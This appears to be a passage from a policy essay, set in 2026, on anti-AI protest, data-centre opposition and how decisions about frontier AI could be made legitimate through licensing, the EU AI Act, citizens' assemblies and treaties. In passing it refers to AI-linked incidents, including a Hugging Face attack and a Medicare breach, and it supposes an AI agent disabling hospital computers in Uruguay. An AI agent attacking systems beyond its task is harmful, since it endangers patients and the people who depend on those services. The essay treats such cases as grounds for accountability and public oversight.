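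The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge to make a decision that Congress has avoided, and judges are usually reluctant to set economic policy. An order would bind only the five defendants, so a lab elsewhere could continue. The case was three weeks old in early December, and a final judgment could take years. But suing has an advantage over marching, because a judge can't ignore a claim the way a prime minister can ignore a crowd, and has to rule on it and give reasons.

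### Data centres and the power to refuse

People who live near a proposed data centre can often contest it through their local council. The developer may need the council to change what the land can be used for, and residents can speak at the hearing and vote against the councillors at the next election. They usually complain about noise, water, farmland and electricity bills. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026), an opinion piece arguing that residents should have a say, cites the International Energy Agency's finding that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total demand grew by 3%.

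Local opponents have stopped many data centre projects in the United States. Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy, counted at least 25 that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted 20 projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Developers had said they would spend a total of $98 billion on them. These were two-thirds of the projects Data Center Watch was following, but it follows contested ones, so the share for all data centres would be far lower. The delayed projects may also still go ahead.

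A local government's refusal may not stop a project. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a very large data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled within weeks because it could not afford to defend the decision in court. The project went ahead for OpenAI and Oracle.

The marches have no comparable list of successes, so opposition achieves more where somebody local can say no. It is harder to tell whether opposition also gathers in those places rather than where the danger is greatest. The residents of Saline Township are no more exposed to a dangerous model than people in London or Canberra, so fear of AI alone can't explain why they objected more than others. But a data centre brings noise and traffic to the same place where the planning decision is made, and residents might have fought just as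 hard over a warehouse for that reason.

Loudoun County in Virginia helps to separate the effect of nuisance on protest from the effect of a power of refusal. It has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and for years its rules let developers build them in many areas without a vote by the county's elected board. Residents complained anyway, and in March 2025 the board voted to require its approval for each new one. The nuisance came first, and protest helped to create the power of refusal. Having such a power probably makes protest more worthwhile, but people don't always wait for it.

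### Does exclusion cause protest?

Exclusion from decisions about frontier AI doesn't by itself explain who protests, because almost everyone is excluded and hardly any of them march. It also doesn't explain why sign-ups jumped when they did, since people were just as excluded in August 2026 as in September. The incidents and warnings are the obvious candidates for what changed.

News coverage probably contributed a great deal to PauseAI's surge. OpenAI had acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face in July, but the surge came in September, after Coxon's warning gave reporters a person and a prediction to write about. If the facts of the attack had been enough, the surge should have come earlier. Schönfelder notes that protesters also stage events for the media, and the December marchers carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, reported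 on a London march of only a few hundred people for Telugu readers in India. But people who signed up in September had also learned that a researcher had left a leading lab because he was afraid of what it was building, so the surge is consistent with both media amplification and a sensible response to new evidence.

Cultural outlook explains who joins a protest better than when they join, because few people change their outlook within a fortnight. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pick out the dangers that support their preferred way of life. In their view, egalitarians, for example, worry about pollution partly because it justifies restraining big business. Pull The Plug's invitation to trade unionists and climate campaigners fits this theory, though Rehman's enthusiasm for extending life with technology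 fits it less well. Surveys have found that such outlooks explain only a modest part of the differences in how people see risks.

Economic interest explains some of the other protests. Artists want payment for their work and employees want to keep their jobs. Huck cites a survey in which 35% of graduates thought AI was threatening their career prospects. But a volunteer who interrupts her degree to campaign against extinction is giving up income, at least for now. Dislike of a local nuisance drives much of the opposition to data centres, but it can't explain the London marches, because nobody was proposing to build a data centre where people marched.

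The anti-nuclear movement had the same mixture of motives, and its longer history makes some of them easier to tell apart. In February 1975, people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. Many were local winegrowers who feared that steam from the cooling towers would harm their grapes, and others feared radiation. A few days later about 28,000 demonstrators came, and the plant was never finished. The protest took place four years before the Three Mile Island accident, so a large movement could form without a famous accident.

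Accidents nevertheless made the movement much larger. The sociologist Edward Walsh found that serious local protest around Three Mile Island began only after the accident in March 1979. Residents had lived beside the plant for years and had no more say in how it ran before the accident than after it. That May, at least 65,000 people demonstrated in Washington. Walsh and his colleague Rex Warland later found that most local people who opposed restarting the undamaged reactor gave no help to the groups fighting it. Similarly, most people who signed up with PauseAI stayed home in November.

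A German march in 1979 shows how hard it is to divide the credit between a protest and an accident. Farmers left the Gorleben area by tractor on 25 March to protest against a planned nuclear waste centre. The accident at Three Mile Island happened on 28 March, and about 100,000 people met the farmers in Hanover three days later. The farmers had already set out, but the accident probably drew some of the crowd. Nobody can say how many people it drew, because there was no similar march without an accident to compare.

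In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Exclusion from policymaking seems to have affected how people protested, and what they achieved, more than whether they protested. All four countries had substantial movements, although their citizens had very different chances to influence policy. Swedes and Americans worked more through elections, hearings and courts, while the French and Germans relied more on confrontation. American and German opponents could delay reactors by challenging their licences. In France, where the state was hardest to obstruct, most of the programme went ahead.

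Four countries are too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation, and AI protest is too recent for a similar comparison. The best test would be to give people a real say over AI in one place and see whether they protest less. Cambridge, Massachusetts, nearly provided such a test with genetic research, but by the time objections had died down, the city also wanted the jobs, which may have contributed to the change.

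## What would make the decision legitimate to those exposed

A decision is legitimate when the people it binds or exposes have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree. Someone who loses a planning appeal, for example, may still accept the result if she thinks the inspector was fair. People outside the AI labs could have good reason to accept a decision because of who took part in it, how the labs made it or how well it turned out.

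The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on participation and legitimacy based on good results. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added a third basis, the quality of the procedure, such as whether decision-makers hear evidence, give reasons and answer to somebody. A decision can have one kind of legitimacy without another. Passengers have no vote on the design of a wing, but they accept flying because engineers follow strict procedures and crashes are rare.

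Good results do little to make a catastrophic risk legitimate. They arrive after the decision, and a lab that risks everyone's lives and avoids disaster may only have been lucky, like the engineer in Hansson's example whose unreinforced bridge held. A long safety record would be evidence that a lab's procedures work, as it is in aviation, but the record of earlier models is weaker evidence about a new frontier model, which can do things they couldn't. People exposed to a new model therefore have to judge the decision mainly by who took part and how.

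### Should everyone affected have a say?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that may seriously harm them.
2. Decisions about frontier AI may seriously harm almost everyone.
3. Only the labs and a few governments have a real say in those decisions.

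So almost everyone has an unmet claim to a say in the decision. The incidents of 2026 and the labs' own warnings support the premise about harm, and hardly anyone disputes who decides. The premise that being affected entitles people to a say is more controversial. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected that if four men propose to one woman, her choice greatly affects them all, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it.

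The woman has a right to decide alone, and none of the men has a right to marry her. But people do have a claim not to be exposed to serious harm without a justification. The principle therefore works better for people in danger than for people who would only be disappointed. It would give a say to patients whose hospital an AI agent might attack, but not to a software company that a better model might put out of business.

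A further difficulty is that the decision determines who is affected. Suppose a lab is considering whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them might expose hospitals in Kenya to attack, while keeping them private would not. If only those affected could vote, nobody could list the voters until the vote was over.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin replied that the list should include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. The Kenyans would then have a vote whatever the lab chose. But almost any decision could have an outcome that affects almost anyone, particularly if voters can also change the question. Goodin accepted that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Since no such electorate exists, he also considered second-best arrangements, such as limits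 on what a country may do to outsiders and compensation for those it harms.

David Owen (2012) rejected Goodin's move from actual to possible effects. David Miller (2009) objected on more practical grounds that voters need enough trust and common understanding to argue with one another and accept defeat, and that an electorate that changed with every question would have little of either. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. An illustrator would then have more say over copyright than someone who draws for fun, but everyone would have about the same stake in a decision that risked human extinction.

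Miller's objection is convincing against world referendums on training runs, but less so against the claim that those exposed should have a say, because a government can owe a hearing or legal protection to people who will never vote in its elections. Goodin's conclusion is also less odd for frontier AI than for most decisions, since a serious accident could affect almost anyone. No existing arrangement comes close to including everyone exposed, but some leave out fewer people or protect outsiders better.

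| Arrangement | Who is represented | Power over a lab | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing law | The country's voters | Can block training or release there | People abroad, children |
| Talks between leaders and labs | The leader's voters, indirectly | Requests and threats | Parliament, people abroad |
| EU AI Act | Voters in 27 countries | Fines and removal from the EU market | People outside the EU |
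| Citizens' assembly | A sample of one population | Usually only advice | Those who decline to join, many small minorities |
| A lab's own consultation | Whomever the lab recruits | Whatever the lab grants | Everyone else |

### Licences and weekend phone calls

A licensing law would bar a lab from training or releasing a model until a public authority had approved it. Eleven British MPs from three parties concluded more broadly, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

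Britain has no frontier AI law, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models, depends on the labs' cooperation. The MPs listed ten gaps, including no definition of acceptable risk and no power to halt a deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates the existing regulators. It also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, which are often weaker.

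Some legislators want to go further than licensing. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes British and American bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill. They make up only about a twentieth of the two houses, and the government said a ban was not the right approach.

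Under a licensing law, a lab would have to show its evidence to somebody it hadn't chosen, and voters could remove politicians who set the limits badly. Both are good reasons to accept a decision one dislikes. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British law could keep their models off sale in Britain but wouldn't stop the developers from training them. An American law could stop more of them, but only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote out the politicians who set its limits.

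Leaders can also talk to the labs directly, which is much faster than passing a law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham spoke on 28 November to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their research. Two days later he told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the AI Security Institute, but without a frontier AI law he has little power to require either.

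President Trump has more power over the labs. Austin recounts that Trump threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, then signed the White House Accord with them. The next morning, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several signatories. Days later, Trump appointed Ferguson to a task force that manages the government's relationship with the same companies. Austin argues that the Accord gives the labs informal permission to coordinate on safety, but that the administration could withdraw this permission if they used it to slow down.

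In Trump's defence, he was elected, unlike Amodei or Sam Altman. But voters can't judge a bargain if they can't see its terms. A lab that depends on a president's goodwill also has a reason to please him, regardless of how that affects the people exposed to its models.

### Kusche's objection to the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. It places further duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of the models' "systemic risk". The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it would offer little protection against an incident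 like the Medicare breach.

The sociologist Isabel Kusche, who works with Luhmann's theory, argues that the Act runs into contradictions because it treats almost every possible harm as a harm to fundamental rights. The legislators treated rights such as privacy and equal treatment both as a fixed standard and as things AI might damage. Kusche concedes that this is less paradoxical than it looks, because these rights are broad principles that courts weigh against other interests. A law can also protect something because it is at risk without contradicting itself, as laws against burglary do.

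Kusche's better argument is that the AI Act's classification of risks cannot separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Regulators of nuclear power could at least try to estimate the chance of an accident and leave politicians to decide whether to accept it, though Kusche acknowledges that this separation was never complete. Under the AI Act, nobody can judge whether a system threatens equality or democracy without first deciding how much those values matter. Legislators negotiated the list of high-risk uses without stating a rule for what belonged on it. Much of the remaining detail falls to technical standards bodies, which have no experience with fundamental rights and may end up ranking values without anybody noticing.

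She also finds the idea of "trustworthy" AI circular, because people are supposed to trust a system for respecting their rights, but they need that trust only because the system might violate those rights. Like Paaßen and colleagues, she adds that trust makes no difference to people who can't refuse.

Kusche predicts that the Act won't create the conditions for trustworthy AI. That may be right, but political negotiation over the list is not a defect in itself, because elected politicians ought to rank values and people can challenge a list more easily than a probability that experts have guessed. Legitimacy suffers more when the ranking happens in meetings that few outsiders attend. A large lab can pay staff to go to every meeting about a technical standard or a code of practice, while most of the people affected will never hear of those meetings.

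### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers invite people at random and then choose from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, ethnicity and social background, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen in this way spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 discussing abortion, a subject politicians had long avoided. Most favoured legalising it, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

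The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens produced 20 proposals at an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers started with 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office drew at random from people aged 16 and over. The University of Geneva helped run the assembly, but the main organiser was an AI research centre, which is not an obviously neutral host for a debate about whether to slow AI research.

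In March 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a different sort of assembly, a stakeholder assembly, whose members come because of their work or interest in the subject. It brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the public for one day, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. They talked at 13 tables, and the university drew up 16 recommendations for the Scottish and British governments. *Governing the Future* (University of Edinburgh, 2026) attributes the recommendations to the university and describes them as "shaped by" the discussions.

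Ireland's assembly also had 99 members, but they voted on their own conclusions after months of work. The Edinburgh event's most important recommendation was a standing citizens' assembly on AI, closer to the Irish model, that would give a say to the people most affected, including children. Neither government has to reply, but the British government does have to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights within two months.

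Other British exercises have dealt with narrower subjects. *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025) reports on an assembly in one region, and *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (The Health Foundation, 2026) combines a poll with public deliberation across the UK.

In its *About Us*, Pull The Plug calls on the government to fund binding assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and says it will set one up itself if the government won't. Assemblies are attractive because their members have no donors or re-election to worry about. But a binding assembly would let a hundred or so people overrule a parliament, and voters could not remove them if they decided badly.

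Citizens' assemblies without binding powers can be easy to ignore. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens spent nine months on climate policy, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and his government weakened many others. The members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their work. A reasonable compromise would require a parliament to debate and vote on an assembly's recommendations by a fixed date.

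Small assemblies also miss small groups. If a group makes up a share *s* of the population and organisers choose *n* members purely at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the group is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If a group makes up 1% of the population, a randomly selected assembly of 40 has a 33% chance of including at least one of its members, and an assembly of 100 has a 63% chance. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but only if they already know that it is particularly exposed, and with a new technology they often won't.

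### What the labs have asked the public

The labs have run their own consultations. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a small experimental model on the result. Both were early experiments with much weaker models than today's. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave, and it changed some of its written rules in response.

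These consultations were about how a chatbot should answer people. That matters to hundreds of millions of users, but the consultations did not cover whether to train a more capable model or how much testing to require before releasing it. The labs also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Daly notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. OpenAI could start by asking a random sample of people what evidence of safety they would want before a release, and promising to publish the answer and follow it.

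### Why not leave it to the experts?

A lab's staff know its models better than any voter does, and the public is sometimes badly wrong about technology. Critics of binding assemblies cite vaccines, nuclear power and GM food as examples. But assembly members hear from experts before they decide, and that worked well for the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Still, participatory exercises have a mixed record. The open part of Britain's "GM Nation?" debate exaggerated opposition to GM food. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care, after a citizens' assembly had recommended reform. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the assembly was not entirely to blame.

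Expert knowledge is a good reason to let experts estimate the chance of an accident, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how large a chance other people must bear, just as a surgeon still needs the patient's consent. The experts also don't have to work for the lab, which profits from the release, because a regulator can employ its own.

Speed is a harder problem. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, accepts that they are slow, expensive and difficult to scale up, and a frontier model can be out of date before an assembly has finished discussing it. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* sensibly argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which benefits from slow discussion, but that others should diagnose urgent technical incidents. An assembly could therefore help set the limits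 in advance, and officials with technical staff could apply them to each model.

Competition gives labs and governments another reason not to let the public slow them down. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compares the race to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Suppose that the shared slowdown is worth *S* to a lab and the lead is worth *H*, and that a lab gets nothing if it slows down and any rival doesn't. If each of *n* rivals independently keeps to the slowdown with probability *p*, the lab does better by slowing down when

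*p*ⁿ × *S* > *H*

With four rivals and a slowdown worth five times the lead, each rival must be at least 67% likely to cooperate. If the slowdown is worth only twice the lead, the figure rises to 84%. Landemore and Tang conclude that labs and countries need assurance about one another more than they need a world government. They doubt that evaluators engaged by the labs can provide enough assurance, and propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments.

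The comparison works only if every lab prefers the shared slowdown. A lab that thinks the danger is small might prefer to race while its rivals wait, and a guarantee that they will wait makes racing more tempting. A citizens' assembly can't inspect data centres, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to defer to it. But it might make it harder for either government to claim that the public wants a race. The labs' own staff don't all want a race. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

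### Luhmann's doubt about participation

Luhmann doubted that participation could remove the division between people who decide and people who are affected. Participation lets some of the affected people decide, as the vote in Wolfenschiessen did, and leaves everyone else exposed. If 40 citizens approved a model, the rest of their country would still be exposed to a decision made by the lab and 40 strangers.

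Niklas Luhmann's *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (1969) describes how procedures such as trials get people to put up with results they dislike. A woman who argues her case before a judge and loses will find it hard to win sympathy if she then rejects the court. A lab or government could use a citizens' assembly in the same way to isolate its critics, which is a good reason not to let either choose the assembly's question or witnesses.

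But in every parliament, too, a few hundred people decide for millions, including those who voted against them, and few people take that as a reason to let companies decide instead. Participation can't make every affected person a decision-maker, but it can change who decides and whom they must answer to. Forty people who own no shares in the lab, and who will live with the result like everyone else, have less reason than its investors to discount their neighbours' losses.

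### A hospital in Uruguay

Suppose a lab in California trains a model under American law, and an agent running on it disables hospital computers in Uruguay. Uruguayans could not vote for the Congress that could have regulated the lab. As in Australia, a national ban on the lab's products would not have kept the agent out. Uruguayans can sue at home, where the lab may own nothing a court could seize, or in California, at great expense.

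International law offers Uruguay's government some help. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay compensation, and held in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. Later cases developed this into a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders. But Canada and the United States had both agreed to arbitration, and Uruguay could not force the United States to agree to it.

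A duty to notify would be easier to agree on. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell other countries. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that obliges a state to report promptly any nuclear accident that could seriously affect another country. A similar rule for AI could require a lab to tell its own government about a break-in abroad, and require that government to tell the country concerned. Under such a rule, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach about four weeks earlier, but not before OpenAI had noticed it.

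Countries can also agree to consult one another before a decision. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project that could seriously damage a neighbour's environment must notify the neighbour and let its public comment. Belarus built a nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules when it chose the site, but the first reactor began producing electricity the next year. Lithuanians had a right to comment on the project but could not veto it. A frontier model could affect every country, so an international body would probably have to receive the lab's safety evidence on behalf of them all.

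Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists human control, openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents and independent checks among the aims. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on a global convention. Any agreement would have little effect on the leading labs unless both the United States and China joined. Uruguay is not in the G20.

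Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, is calling for international talks to include local assemblies and a global one. That would be fairer than leaving everything to large countries, but it would still give Uruguayans very little say. If organisers chose 100 people at random from around the world, the chance of including even one Uruguayan would be about 4%.

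A treaty could protect Uruguayans better than a seat in such an assembly. It could require the United States to consider harm to foreigners when it licenses its labs, and to let foreign victims claim compensation in American courts on the same terms as Americans. Uruguay would have almost no part in the lab's decisions, but the treaty would limit what the lab could do to Uruguayans and give them a way to recover their losses. This is much like the second-best arrangements that Goodin considered.
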